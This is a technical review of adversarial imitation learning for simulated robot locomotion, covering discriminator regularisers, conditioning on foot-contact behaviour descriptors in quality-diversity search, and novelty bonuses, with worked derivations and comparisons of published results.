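Yu and colleagues tried gradient penalties and Wasserstein GAN training in the setting most relevant here, where PPGA trains many different policies against one reward model. In preliminary experiments on simulated locomotion, they saw only "negligible effects" on stability, though they give no figures. They expect instability to be worse when the policies are so varied.

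Their alternative, WAE-WGAIL, moves the critic into the latent space of a Wasserstein auto-encoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and reconstructs the input from that code. Training keeps the squared reconstruction error low while matching the overall distribution of codes to a simple prior. The critic then compares the expert's codes with the learner's. Yu and colleagues chose this auto-encoder because it trains stably and has a well-organised latent space. Their full method also adds a behaviour descriptor and an exploration bonus, so its overall scores do not show how much the critic contributes.

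### The large comparison of 2021

Orsini and colleagues compared gradient penalties, spectral normalisation, mixup and PUGAIL. They also included three general regularisers: dropout (which switches off random units during training), weight decay (which shrinks the weights) and a bonus for undecided outputs. They trained more than 500,000 agents, with random settings for over 50 design choices.

Five of the ten tasks, including Humanoid, involved walking or running. The other five used a simulated five-fingered hand that aligns a pen, opens a door or hammers in a nail, and two of these five had human demonstrations. Each task came with 11 demonstrations, but the algorithms used only every 20th pair, so 11 full episodes of 1,000 steps supplied 550 pairs.

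Spectral normalisation did best overall, with gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay about equal and only slightly behind. Regularisers made little or no difference on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, where agents trained without one performed excellently. They mattered on Humanoid and the hand tasks, and more with human demonstrations than with synthetic ones. PUGAIL did best on the two tasks with human data.

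This may be partly because other settings were already regularising the discriminator. Without explicit regularisation, the best learning rate for the discriminator was one millionth, at least 100 times lower than the best rate for the reinforcement-learning agent. A single hidden layer was enough on every task.

Orsini and colleagues scored agents by their true return over the course of training. They did not vary the number of demonstrations or test discriminators on fresh expert episodes, so the gains could come from less memorisation or from steadier training. They also used the true reward to choose settings, which someone with 11 demonstrations and no reward function cannot do.

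### Results since then

Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) asked in *C-GAIL* whether GAIL would converge to the expert's policy even with unlimited data. They modelled GAIL as a system of differential equations and found that training would not stay at the point where the policy equals the expert's and the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere. The entropy bonus in GAIL's objective, which rewards random action choices to maintain exploration, pushes the policy away from the expert's.

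C-GAIL adds −k(D − ½) to the discriminator's update, which amounts to a penalty of (k/2)(D − ½)² in the loss. In a simplified version with one-step episodes, training provably converges if it starts close enough to the desired point. The proof also needs a correction to the policy's update that contains the expert's action probabilities, which a learner doesn't know. In practice, C-GAIL adds a regularisation term to the training loss. With four demonstrations on each of five simulated control tasks, it sped up convergence and reduced the swings in return.

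The penalty also partly limits the effect of memorisation. If it covers the same samples as the loss, k = 10 lowers the discriminator's ideal output at recorded pairs from 1 to 0.65 and raises it elsewhere from 0 to 0.35. The learner then receives a reward of 0.43 per step instead of 0, whatever it does, so any guidance towards the recorded pairs still has to come from the smoothness of the network.

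The ranking of 2021 has not held up everywhere. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, repeated part of the comparison on three miniature video games with 10 demonstrations each, again using every 20th step. They tested GAIL's reward and a new one, which they had found by letting a language model recombine known formulas:

r(x) = ½ · sigmoid(x) · (tanh(x) + 1),

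where x is the discriminator's estimate of log(ρ_E/ρ_π). This reward never exceeds 1 and nearly vanishes for poor behaviour. At x = −2 it is 0.002, while GAIL's is 0.127. The scores below are averages over the three games, with 0 for a random policy and 1 for the expert.

| Regulariser | GAIL's reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Weight decay | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.73 | 0.61 |
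| Spectral normalisation | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.73 | 0.85 |

With GAIL's reward, the average score across games was highest without a regulariser and lowest with spectral normalisation, but the effects varied by game. The gradient penalty raised GAIL's score on Breakout and Space Invaders but cut it from 1.18 to 0.52 on Asterix. Chirra and colleagues took their settings from the 2021 study, which had tuned them for robots, so spectral normalisation might improve with better settings. Even so, a regulariser's value clearly depends on the task and on the formula that turns the discriminator's outputs into rewards.

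*Latent Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports the most impressive recent scores from very little data. It starts from the premise that a limit on the critic's slope is only as useful as the distance used to measure that slope. Two states can have similar coordinates even though one leads easily to the goal and the other is on the wrong side of a wall, and a smooth critic has to give them similar scores.

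They therefore learn a new distance before imitation begins. A network learns from 10,000 random transitions to predict how likely the agent is to reach state s₊ from state s when heading for a goal z. The prediction has the form φ(s)ᵀ T(z) ψ(s₊), and φ(s) becomes the new description of the state. A Wasserstein critic with a gradient penalty then compares the learner's transitions with the expert's in terms of φ.

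LWAIL received one demonstration per task, without the expert's actions. The three older methods in the last rows of the table did receive the actions. WDAIL is an earlier Wasserstein method that uses ordinary distances. A score of 100 corresponds to a reference expert.

| | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert data | 113 | 88 | 107 | 117 |
| LWAIL | 109 | 90 | 107 | 91 |
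| LWAIL without φ | 108 | 86 | 62 | 41 |
| WDAIL | 108 | 38 | 126 | 88 |
| DiffAIL | 96 | 33 | 134 | 81 |
| GAIL | 8 | 0 | 2 | −2 |

The critic with its gradient penalty was nearly sufficient by itself on Hopper and HalfCheetah, but the learned distance was necessary on Walker2d and Ant. DiffAIL's score on Walker2d excludes runs that collapsed, and when Yang and colleagues extended DiffAIL's training to two million steps, it consistently collapsed before the end. A discriminator that better recognises new expert pairs evidently doesn't guarantee stable training.

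GAIL's near-zero scores should be read with some caution, since GAIL did far better on three of these four tasks in the single-demonstration runs by Wang and colleagues. They reported the best return during training, whereas Yang and colleagues reported results after one million steps. The scores also depend heavily on the reinforcement-learning algorithm. LWAIL normally uses TD3, and its average score dropped from 99 to 25 with PPO instead. A poor score in this table can therefore reflect slow policy learning as much as a bad reward.

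More demonstrations made almost no difference to LWAIL. Its average score was 99.1 with one demonstration, 98.7 with five, 99.1 with ten and 99.7 with the whole expert data set of a million transitions. If memorisation had been limiting its performance, more data should have raised the score.

A maze experiment tested more directly whether the reward could guide behaviour away from the recordings. A ball had to reach a goal after a single demonstration, and random noise shifted its starting state. In the medium-sized maze, LWAIL scored 145 with φ and 118 without it when there was no noise, and 143 and −17 when the noise was moderate. The learned distance let the reward guide the ball from unfamiliar starting points, where smoothness in ordinary coordinates failed. However, the ball had only one goal, which the demonstration showed.

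### The gait nobody demonstrated

In the hopping example, where the demonstrations show only the left leg, guiding the policy back to the demonstrated behaviour is not enough. PUGAIL's ideal output ηρ_E/ρ_π is zero on every right-leg pair, whatever η is. C-GAIL's penalty, with k = 10, raises the output for hopping on the right leg to 0.35, but it gives lying on the ground the same output.

A smooth discriminator gives some reward for hopping on the right leg, but the amount depends on how far the hop is from the recorded pairs. A flawless right-leg hop is far from them because the positions of the two legs are exchanged, so it may well earn less than a stumble halfway through a left-leg hop, which is close to them. An information bottleneck is no better suited to the problem, because its encoder keeps whatever best separates the expert's samples from the learner's. When the learner uses both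 legs and the expert only one, the choice of leg separates them well, so the encoder is likely to keep it.

Nothing in DiffAIL's training teaches it to restore right-leg pairs well, since training raises its error on whatever the learner does and the expert does not. LWAIL and WAE-WGAIL change the distance, which might bring the two gaits closer together, but the Wasserstein distance to the expert is still smallest when the learner does exactly what the expert did, so training still favours the left leg.

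Very heavy regularisation can favour new gaits as a side effect. As the discriminator's outputs flatten towards 0.5, GAIL's reward approaches log 2 at every step, so any policy that stays upright collects more reward where a fall ends the episode. Orsini and colleagues found signs of this bias on tasks with episodes of varying length, where GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives until they corrected for early endings. A robot trained on this kind of reward learns to stay upright, but it receives as much reward for standing still as for hopping.

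To reward hops on either leg equally and stumbles less, the discriminator would have to respond to how well the agent hops but not to which leg it uses. A general regulariser contains no information about which of these differences to ignore.

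## What changes when the reward model is given a behaviour descriptor?

A behaviour descriptor contains task knowledge that general regularisers lack, because a person has chosen which features of a gait it records. *Quality Diversity Imitation Learning* (Wan and colleagues, October 2024) proposed using this knowledge inside the reward model. In this method, called measure conditioning, the discriminator receives the state, the action and the single-step descriptor δ(s), which for a walker lists the feet on the ground. *Diversifying Robot Locomotion Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity* (Wan, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a reworked version of the paper, leaves out measure conditioning.

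### Three versions of the method

The simplest version changes GAIL in one place, replacing D(s, a) with D(s, a, δ(s)). The discriminator minimises

−E_E[log D(s, a, δ(s))] − E_π[log(1 − D(s, a, δ(s)))],

where E_E and E_π are again averages over expert and learner samples, and the learned reward is

r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a, δ(s))).

For Humanoid, the discriminator's input grows from 244 numbers to 246. The algorithm computes δ(s) for every step of the learner's episodes and for every recorded state, so the demonstrations must contain enough information to work out which feet touched the ground. The policy still chooses its actions from the state alone.

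The pseudocode uses D itself as the reward instead of the formula. When D outputs 0.99, the formula gives a reward of 4.61 and the pseudocode gives 0.99. A comment beside the line reads "GAIL batch reward", so the line is probably shorthand for the usual formula. The complete method adds a bonus for reaching empty archive cells, and Wan and colleagues call the combination MConbo-GAIL.

In the version based on VAIL, the descriptor enters the encoder that produces the noisy code z. The discriminator and the encoder E′ together minimise

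E_E[−log D(z)] + E_π[−log(1 − D(z))] + β · (E[KL(E′(z | s, a, δ(s)) ‖ p(z))] − I_c),

where each z is a random draw from E′(z | s, a, δ(s)), p(z) is the default distribution of codes, and β is the multiplier that enforces the information budget I_c. (The paper prints log(−D) in the expert term, which has no value for outputs between 0 and 1, so −log D must be what it means.) The reward is −log(1 − D(μ(s, a, δ(s)))), where μ is the mean code.

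Wan and colleagues set I_c to 0.5. With natural logarithms, that is about 0.72 bits per sample, less than the one bit needed to record exactly whether one foot is on the ground if both states are equally likely. Any information the code keeps about the descriptor therefore leaves less room for the joint angles and everything else.

A month later came the auto-encoder version, mCWAE-WGAIL, which Yu, Wan and colleagues (2024) first posted in November and published in 2025 in *Imitation from Diverse Behaviors*. It extends their WAE-WGAIL, in which a critic compares compressed codes of expert and learner samples. The input to the auto-encoder becomes x = (s, a, δ(s)). With Q for the encoder and G for the decoder, training reduces

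‖x − G(Q(x))‖² + λ · d(codes, prior),

where d measures how far the overall distribution of codes is from a simple prior and λ sets the weight of that term. The critic then scores Q(x).

The decoder has to reconstruct the descriptor as well as the state and the action, so this is the only version whose loss directly penalises leaving δ(s) out of the code. The penalty is small, though. If each of Humanoid's 244 state and action entries has a variance of 1, a decoder that always outputs the average foot contact adds at most 0.25 per foot to the squared error, or 0.5 in total. That is about 0.2 per cent of the total variance in the data the auto-encoder reconstructs.

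### Two reasons for conditioning

Wan and colleagues argue that the descriptor is coarse, so many different states share it. A long stride and a short stride have different joint angles, yet in both the walker spends most of its time on one foot. The discriminator should then be able to apply what it learns about foot contact from a few demonstrations to states outside them, making the reward there "more indicative of expert behavior". They expect this to matter most where the demonstrations give too little information about location. In support, they report that average return on HalfCheetah was lower when they removed δ(s) and kept the bonus.

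Suppose, for illustration, that the discriminator relies only on foot contact. The expert has both feet down 20 per cent of the time and one foot down 80 per cent of the time, while a shuffling beginner has these shares reversed. The ideal output is then 0.2 when both feet are down and 0.8 when one is, which gives rewards of 0.22 and 1.61. The beginner earns an average of 0.50 per step. If it then tries a stride length that no demonstration shows, but with the expert's pattern of foot contact, it earns 1.33 per step until the discriminator is next retrained, so the reward guides it even in states outside the demonstrations.

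But marching on the spot with the same foot contact also earns 1.33. To score walking higher than marching, the discriminator has to use the other 244 numbers, which are the ones it can memorise.

Yu and colleagues condition the reward on the descriptor for a different reason. They argue that different behaviours need different rewards, so the reward should be sensitive to the descriptor's value at the current state. This is hard to combine with the argument from coarse descriptions, in which Wan and colleagues want the descriptor to make rewards more alike for different states with the same foot contact. A network that takes the descriptor as an extra input can have both effects to some extent, or neither, depending on the loss and the data.

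### The ideal discriminator with an extra input

The following derivation is not from either paper. Suppose the state already determines which feet are on the ground. Let d stand for the descriptor input. Then the expert's distribution over triples (s, a, d) equals ρ_E(s, a) when d = δ(s) and zero for any other d. The same holds for the learner with ρ_π. On the triples that actually occur, the ideal output is

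D*(s, a, δ(s)) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)),

exactly as it was without the descriptor. With unlimited data and capacity, conditioning leaves every reward unchanged, including the reward of zero for hopping on a leg the expert never used.

Adding the behaviour descriptor as an input does not prevent memorisation either, because a reward model that outputs 1 on the recorded pairs and 0 everywhere else still minimises the loss on the finite data set.

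The GAIL loss does not force the discriminator to use δ(s). The discriminator in these experiments has two hidden layers of 100 units, and for Humanoid, adding the descriptor increases the number of weights and biases from 34,701 to 34,901. If training sets the 200 new weights to zero, the network becomes an ordinary GAIL discriminator. It can therefore still represent every function it could without the descriptor, including those that fit the 4,000 recorded pairs too closely.

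This conclusion also applies to the VAIL version. If the state determines δ(s), a sufficiently flexible encoder can compute it from s and produce the same codes, so the same solutions fit within the information budget with or without the extra input.

The result is different if the state leaves some doubt about foot contact. The ratio that determines the ideal output becomes

ρ_E(s, a, d) / ρ_π(s, a, d) = [ρ_E(s, a) / ρ_π(s, a)] · [P_E(d | s, a) / P_π(d | s, a)].

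The last factor compares how often the expert and the learner touch the ground in what looks like the same situation. Suppose both visit a pair equally often, but the expert's foot is down in 90 per cent of those visits and the learner's in 30 per cent. Without the descriptor, the ideal output is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69. With it, the output is 0.75 and the reward is 1.39 when the foot is down, and the output is 0.125 and the reward is 0.13 when it is not.

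The behaviour descriptor gives a learner useful new information for matching the expert. It also makes the expert and the learner easier to tell apart, since an ideal classifier never does worse with an extra input. This is the opposite of regularisation, which is supposed to limit what the discriminator can distinguish.

### Does the state already contain foot contact?

Wan and colleagues list the sizes of the states but do not say whether they include foot contact. HalfCheetah and Walker2d, which move in a vertical plane, have states of 17 or 18 numbers. Each has six driven joints, so its horizontal position, height, tilt and joint angles make nine coordinates. Adding their velocities gives 18 numbers, or 17 without the horizontal position. If the states follow this usual layout, they do not include a separate contact signal.

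The state can determine foot contact even without such a signal. For a leg with its hip at height h, a thigh of length l₁ at angle α from the vertical, and a shin of length l₂ at angle β, the height of the ankle is

h − l₁ cos α − l₂ cos β.

On flat ground, the torso's height and tilt and the joint angles determine each foot's position and angle, which, together with the foot's size, show whether it touches the floor. Small discrepancies are possible if the simulator registers contact slightly before or after it records the state. The same geometry works in three dimensions, and Humanoid's 227-number state is easily large enough to include the height, orientation and joint angles required. δ(s) therefore probably adds little or no information in all three tasks. It could add a good deal on uneven ground, where the same posture may or may not bring a foot into contact.

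Any benefit on flat ground must therefore come mainly from easier learning. Contact changes abruptly as posture changes. If a 50-centimetre shin is at 45 degrees to the vertical, turning it by one degree moves the ankle about 6 millimetres up or down, which may be enough to lift the foot off the floor. Such a sharp change is hard for a small network to represent, and giving the network δ(s) directly means it does not have to.

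Conditioning on a behaviour descriptor allows a smooth discriminator to respond sharply at the moment of contact. Suppose the discriminator receives joint angles in radians and its logit has a slope of at most 1. A one-degree change in a single joint angle can then raise the discriminator's output from 0.5 to at most 0.504. If that change also switches a contact input in the descriptor from 0 to 1, the output can rise to about 0.73, and the reward from 0.69 to 1.31. Whether the reward should respond to contact depends on the task.

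Researchers could test how much a trained discriminator relies on the descriptor by shuffling the contact values across its inputs, keeping the states and actions fixed, and measuring how much the outputs change. If they change little, the network makes little use of the contact values. A large change would show that it relies on foot contact, but not that this reliance improves the reward for unfamiliar gaits.

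### Foot contact can identify the wrong gait

For the robot that can hop equally well on either leg, foot contact directly reveals the difference that the reward should ignore. Suppose, as before, that the expert hops only on its left leg and the learner divides its time evenly between the two. Each hop spends half its time in the air. A discriminator that used only foot contact would produce these values:

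| Foot on the ground | Expert's time | Learner's time | Ideal output | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 50% | 25% | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| Right | 0% | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Hopping on the left leg earns an average reward of 0.90 per step, and hopping on the right leg earns 0.35. An ideal discriminator with access to the full state would give the right leg zero, so 0.35 is an improvement. But all of the right leg's reward comes from steps in the air, when both gaits have the same contact pattern. A discriminator that also receives joint angles can tell the gaits apart in the air, so it can learn to withhold that reward.

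To keep left-leg and right-leg hopping in separate cells, the archive needs a descriptor δ(s) that distinguishes them. Using the same δ(s) in the discriminator gives it that distinction too, but to reward both gaits equally it needs features that are the same for both, such as the number of feet on the ground.

Varied demonstrations reduce this problem. If some recordings show the left foot down and others the right, neither pattern proves that a gait was not demonstrated. The discriminator can still penalise a policy for using the patterns in different proportions from the expert, and PPGA deliberately produces such policies. A discriminator that relies heavily on contact frequencies would then pull the search back towards the average of the demonstrations.

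### Using the whole episode's descriptor

The papers condition on δ(s). One could instead give the discriminator the episode descriptor m, which identifies the region of the archive that the behaviour belongs to. If m is simply an extra input, the ratio behind the ideal output splits into two factors:

ρ_E(s, a, m) / ρ_π(s, a, m) = [p_E(m) / p_π(m)] · [ρ_E(s, a | m) / ρ_π(s, a | m)].

Here p_E(m) and p_π(m) are the shares of expert and learner data that come from episodes with descriptor m. If no demonstration has a given m, p_E(m) is zero, so an ideal discriminator outputs zero and the reward is zero at every step of an episode with that m, however well the robot moves. Four demonstrations occupy at most four of the 2,500 cells in Humanoid's archive. An ideal discriminator that received m rounded to the nearest cell would therefore give no reward in at least 2,496 of them.

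This reward would be extremely localised, and it would also encourage memorisation. Given exact values of m, the discriminator could recognise each demonstration by its descriptor, much as Żołna and colleagues' discriminator recognised demonstrations by the initial positions of coloured blocks. Even a new episode by the same expert would usually have a slightly different m. A real network would smooth over some of these differences, but the loss would push it towards using them.

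The factor p_E(m)/p_π(m) disappears if training compares expert and learner samples only when they have the same m. The ideal output is then

D*(s, a, m) = ρ_E(s, a | m) / (ρ_E(s, a | m) + ρ_π(s, a | m)).

The discriminator now scores how closely a policy's movement matches the way the expert would move with the same foot-contact shares, so it can no longer penalise a policy merely for having an unusual descriptor. This is much closer to the comparison needed for an archive of varied gaits.

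However, ρ_E(s, a | m) is undefined when no demonstration has that m, so the formula does not define a reward there. The network's output then depends entirely on how it generalises from other values of m. With four demonstrations, this is true of almost every cell. If the expert's style changes gradually with m, the network might infer suitable rewards for some values between those demonstrated, but the demonstrations alone could not show whether it had.

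Matching on δ(s) is more practical, because a two-legged walker has only four contact patterns and a few varied demonstrations may include them all. In the shuffling example, the expert has both feet down 20 per cent of the time and the learner 80 per cent. Multiplying the weight of the expert's samples by 4 when both feet are down, and by 1/4 when one foot is down, makes the shares equal. The discriminator must then separate expert from learner by posture, velocity or action within each contact pattern.

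Under this scheme, a policy could spend more time on both feet without losing reward for that alone, but the reward would also no longer discourage shuffling. Matching could not help with the undemonstrated hop, because the recordings contain no samples with only the right foot down and no choice of weights can create them.

The published loss adds the behaviour descriptor δ(s) as an input and draws expert and learner samples in their natural proportions. It does not make a matched comparison between them, though the method's name could suggest that it does.

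### Restricting what the discriminator can use

A regulariser in the strict sense has to rule out some discriminators or make them more costly. Adding an input to an otherwise unrestricted network does neither. Hiding part of the state would. If the discriminator sees only some function φ(s, a) of the state and action, its ideal output is

ρ_E(φ) / (ρ_E(φ) + ρ_π(φ)),

where ρ_E(φ) and ρ_π(φ) are the frequencies of each value of φ in the two sets. When φ is foot contact alone, a two-legged walker has at most four possible values. The discriminator has only four numbers to learn from 4,000 recorded steps, and it cannot memorise individual pairs.

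The reward would be stable but not very informative. A Humanoid lying on its back with its feet in the air has the same δ(s) as one sprinting with both feet off the ground. Contact frequencies over a whole episode would distinguish the two, but the reward at those moments would be the same.

A richer set of features could include the number of feet on the ground, the forward speed and the height of the torso. Left-leg and right-leg hops would then look alike and earn equal rewards, while a stumble would differ in speed or height. But choosing these features requires knowing in advance what makes a gait good, and forward speed and an upright torso are already close to the true reward, which imitation was supposed to avoid specifying.

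A less drastic option would be to apply the information bottleneck to the state and action but let δ(s) bypass it. The discriminator could then use foot contact without penalty but would still be penalised for using details of posture, which would favour the coarse description. In Wan and colleagues' VAIL version, δ(s) passes through the encoder with everything else, so the bottleneck does not favour it in this way.

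They did test a discriminator without part of its usual input, although for another purpose. They replaced D(s, a, δ(s)) with D(s, δ(s)) to imitate an expert whose actions are unavailable, as in a video. They report that this version learned varied policies without losing performance, and they credit the descriptor with making the missing actions easier to infer.

The discriminator only has to score states, though. It does not have to infer actions, which the policy finds by trial and error. The comparison also lacked a version that used s without δ(s), so it does not show that the descriptor was responsible. Yang and colleagues' LWAIL also did well without the expert's actions, and it used no behaviour descriptor.

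### Why conditioning disappears from the 2025 version

Wan and colleagues posted the first version of their paper on 8 October 2024 and the fourth on 14 August 2025. In the version published in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, the discriminator again takes only the state and action, and the VAIL encoder no longer receives δ(s). The GAIL reward in that version is −log(1 − D(s, a)) plus a bonus. The abstract in the proceedings presents the bonus as the paper's contribution and does not mention conditioning.

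The main text of the 2025 version gives no reason for the change. It discusses Yu and colleagues' related method, but only to contrast their bonus for single steps with its own bonus for whole episodes. The derivation above would be one good reason to drop conditioning. The aim may equally have been a simpler method that works with any reward model, since the paper presents the bonus as an addition to many imitation algorithms.

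Comparing scores from the two versions would not show how much conditioning contributed, because the bonus changed at the same time. The 2024 version gave every step a constant 0.5 and added another 0.5 if the episode reached an empty cell. The 2025 version removed the constant and raised the reward for an empty cell to 2 per step.

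## Why is a bonus for new behaviour added to the learned reward?

In 2025, Wan and colleagues removed the behaviour descriptor from the discriminator's input but still used it to give a bonus for behaviour the search had not yet produced. The bonus counters a weakness of policy optimisation, which converges on whatever behaviour the reward favours and then stops collecting data on anything else.

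### How a policy stops trying other gaits

PPO learns only by comparing episodes of the current policy. Suppose the robot from the hopping example starts by using both legs, and the learned reward favours the left. After enough updates it hardly ever hops on the right leg, so PPO has almost no right-leg episodes to compare. The discriminator has none either, so it extrapolates its outputs for right-leg hops from other data.

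PPO also usually shrinks the random noise in the policy's actions as training goes on, which makes the episodes even more alike. Batra and colleagues found that this stopped PPGA from branching into new cells in some environments. They therefore reset the noise to a standard deviation of 1 in every round for Walker2d and HalfCheetah.

PPGA already favours new policies that fill empty cells, but Wan and colleagues observed that the search often got stuck in one region and produced overlapping policies that barely improved the archive. They attribute this to the reward, which strongly influences where the search policy moves next, and they expect the problem to be worse when the reward is learned from a few similar demonstrations.

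### Two bonuses for whole episodes, and one for single steps

The 2024 version of the method adds

p + q · 1[m falls in an empty cell]

to the learned reward at every step of an episode. The bracket equals 1 if the archive holds no policy in the cell for the episode descriptor m, and 0 otherwise. Both p and q are 0.5.

Wan and colleagues added the constant p because they found that a plain 0-or-1 bonus could be sparse and unstable. But the new bonus still takes only two values that differ by q. If all episodes have the same length, p adds the same total to each and cannot change which one has the higher reward. If a fall ends the episode, p also rewards the robot merely for staying upright.

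The 2025 version, called Extrinsic Behavioural Curiosity (EBC), drops the constant. "Extrinsic" means that something outside the policy, in this case the archive, decides what counts as new. With GAIL as the reward model, the total reward is

r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a)) + q · 1[m falls in an empty cell],

with q = 2, a value Wan and colleagues chose after trying 1, 2 and 5 on Humanoid only. This is a large bonus. A learner that matches the expert perfectly earns 0.69 per step from an ideal discriminator, and the discriminator's output has to reach 0.86 before the learned reward alone is worth 2.

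A drawback of both episode bonuses is that the algorithm can compute m only after the episode ends, and then gives every step the same amount. The same stride in the same state can therefore earn a bonus of 2 in one episode and nothing in another, depending on what the robot did in the rest of it. Wan and colleagues call this way of spreading the bonus naive and suggest looking for a more principled one.

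Yu and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring each step separately. Their bonus is

1 / (1 + p(δ(s))),

where p(δ(s)) is the share of visits that went to the same single-step descriptor (it has nothing to do with the constant p above). Rare foot-contact patterns earn more than common ones, and the algorithm can work out the bonus without waiting for the end of the episode.

### The visitation bonus with four contact patterns

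The number of values δ(s) can take limits how finely this bonus can distinguish behaviours. Foot contact on two legs has only four possible values, so only four cells of the single-step descriptor space can be visited, however finely it is divided. Foot contact on four legs has 16, and a continuous descriptor such as foot height could use many more cells.

Suppose a beginner shuffles along with both feet down most of the time:

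| Feet on the ground | Share of visits | Bonus per step |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 70% | 0.59 |
| Left only | 20% | 0.83 |
| Right only | 9% | 0.92 |
| Neither | 1% | 0.99 |

The bonus mildly encourages the robot to lift its feet, which a shuffling robot needs to learn. The rarest pattern is 70 times less common than the most common one, but its bonus is only 1.7 times as large, and the bonuses for any two patterns can differ by at most 0.5.

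Equal visits to the four patterns do not imply a varied archive either. A single policy that spends a quarter of its time in each pattern has m = (0.5, 0.5) and occupies one of Humanoid's 2,500 cells. If that policy produced all the visits, every pattern would earn the same bonus of 0.80, so the bonus would no longer favour any of them, even though the other 2,499 cells were still empty.

The single-step visitation bonus detects differences in contact pattern that the episode bonuses miss. Once the archive contains an alternating walk, a two-footed hop with the same m gets no episode bonus, but the visitation bonus is still higher for whichever contact patterns have been rarer.

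### How each bonus fades

Once the archive holds a policy in a cell, EBC for that cell falls to zero and the 2024 bonus falls to its constant 0.5, regardless of how good the policy is. If a stumbling gait fills the cell first, a better gait with the same descriptor earns no extra bonus, and only the learned reward and the archive's entry rule favour it.

Wan and colleagues note that episodes from PPO training do not enter the archive, which changes only when PPGA inserts new policies. The bonus for an empty cell therefore does not drop immediately, and a policy can earn it repeatedly during its ten PPO iterations.

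Since PPO learns from differences in reward, an episode bonus guides the policy only when some of its episodes reach empty cells and others do not. At the start, the archive is empty and every episode receives the full bonus. Later, when a search policy is deep inside a filled region, no episode receives a bonus, so the bonus does not indicate the direction of the nearest empty cell. To move m by one cell on Humanoid's grid, the robot has to change the contact of one foot on about 20 of 1,000 steps. If its episodes vary less than that, they may all receive the same bonus.

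The pseudocode for the 2024 version labels the bonus "Distance(m, 𝒜)", where 𝒜 is the archive, although the formula only checks whether a cell is empty. A true distance from the stored policies would give a graded signal near the edge of the filled region, but it would still be zero for any episode that lands exactly on an occupied cell.

The visitation bonus never disappears, because it stays between 0.5 and 1 for any share of visits. If a pattern becomes rare again, its bonus rises again. When visits are spread evenly, the bonus becomes a constant, which has the same side effect as p in the 2024 formula.

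### What Lemma 3.1 proves

The theoretical support for EBC is Lemma 3.1 of the 2025 version (Lemma 1 in the 2024 version). In the lemma, the policy's only reward is 1 at every step of an episode that reaches an empty cell, and 0 at every step of any other episode. According to the lemma, if a PPO update raises the expected return, the new policy is at least as likely as the old one to produce an episode in an empty cell.

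The proof is short:

1. All steps of an episode earn the same reward. The discounted return is therefore that reward multiplied by the sum of the discount factors, 1 + γ + γ² + …, up to the last step.
2. If every episode has the same length, this sum is a constant, C.
3. The average of a quantity that is 1 when an event happens and 0 when it doesn't is the probability of the event. The expected return is therefore C times the probability of reaching an empty cell.
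4. By assumption, the update raises the expected return. C has not changed, so the probability must have risen.

The second part of the lemma is about the reverse probability, which is the probability that a particular policy produced an episode, given that the episode reached an empty cell. Wan and colleagues apply Bayes' rule, treating all policies as equally likely beforehand. The reverse probability is then proportional to the one in step 4, so the second part restates the first.

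The proof depends mostly on step 4, which it assumes without proving. PPO works from noisy samples and can make a policy worse. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the method's practical success doesn't depend only on guaranteed improvement.

Step 2 also matters when episodes can end early. The four Walker2d demonstrations lasted between 356 and 1,000 steps. With γ = 0.99, the discount factors add up to 63 over 100 steps and to 100 over 1,000 steps. A policy that reaches empty cells in half of its episodes and falls after 100 steps has an expected return of about 32. A policy that reaches them in 40 per cent of its episodes but lasts 1,000 steps has an expected return of 40. Updating from the first policy to the second would raise the return but make new behaviour less likely, so the lemma does not hold here.

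Even where it holds, the lemma covers only novelty, so a new way of falling over satisfies it as well as a new way of running. It also does not cover the sum of bonus and learned reward, which is what PPO maximises. Suppose an update raises the learned return from 500 to 700 and lowers the chance of reaching an empty cell from 50 to 45 per cent. With q = 2, 1,000 steps and no discounting, the expected bonus falls from 1,000 to 900. The total still rises from 1,500 to 1,600, so PPO's objective improves while the search becomes less exploratory.

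### The bonus inside PPGA's search

PPGA steers its search policy with a weighted mixture of reward and foot contact. With the bonus included, the mixture for a two-legged robot is

g(θ) = |c₀| · [f(θ) + h(θ)] + c₁m₁(θ) + c₂m₂(θ),

where θ stands for the policy's weights, f is the expected learned return and h is the expected total bonus. The bonus therefore affects the first of the three directions from which PPGA builds its branches, and it affects the training that moves the search policy at the end of each round. It does not help decide which policies enter the archive.

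Wan and colleagues expect the bonus and the ranking to reinforce each other. Branches with a large c₀ follow the bonus into empty cells and therefore rank highly. The evolution strategy then raises c₀, which moves the search policy further towards unexplored regions. Once a region is full, h shrinks and the learned reward again has more influence. Existing algorithms such as CMA-ME explore without gradients, but Wan and colleagues consider it more effective to include the incentive in the gradient. They add that the approach may not carry over to methods that don't use policy gradients.

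This mechanism is plausible, but Lemma 3.1 does not establish it. The coefficient c₀ multiplies both f and h, so PPGA cannot increase the bonus without increasing the learned reward by the same factor. If the learned reward dominates the sum, a larger c₀ moves the policy back towards the demonstrations. The pseudocode also rescales the combined reward direction to a standard size before branching, so doubling both terms would leave the rescaled direction unchanged. The effect of the bonus therefore depends on its size relative to the learned reward, which in turn depends on q and the state of the discriminator.

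A policy can also earn the bonus without filling a new cell. The bonus depends on single episodes, whereas Batra and colleagues average the descriptor over ten copies of the environment before they insert a policy into the archive. An erratic policy might produce half its episodes near m = (0.2, 0.8) and half near (0.8, 0.2). Both kinds could earn the bonus, but their average, about (0.5, 0.5), falls in a cell that is already full.

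### A changed incentive and an unchanged loss

The hopping example shows how large the bonus has to be. Suppose the discriminator is ideal, all episodes have the same length, and left-leg hops fall in filled cells while right-leg hops fall in empty ones. If we also ignore PPGA's own contact directions, hopping on the left leg earns at least 0.69 per step, no matter how much time the learner spends on it, and hopping on the right leg earns only the bonus.

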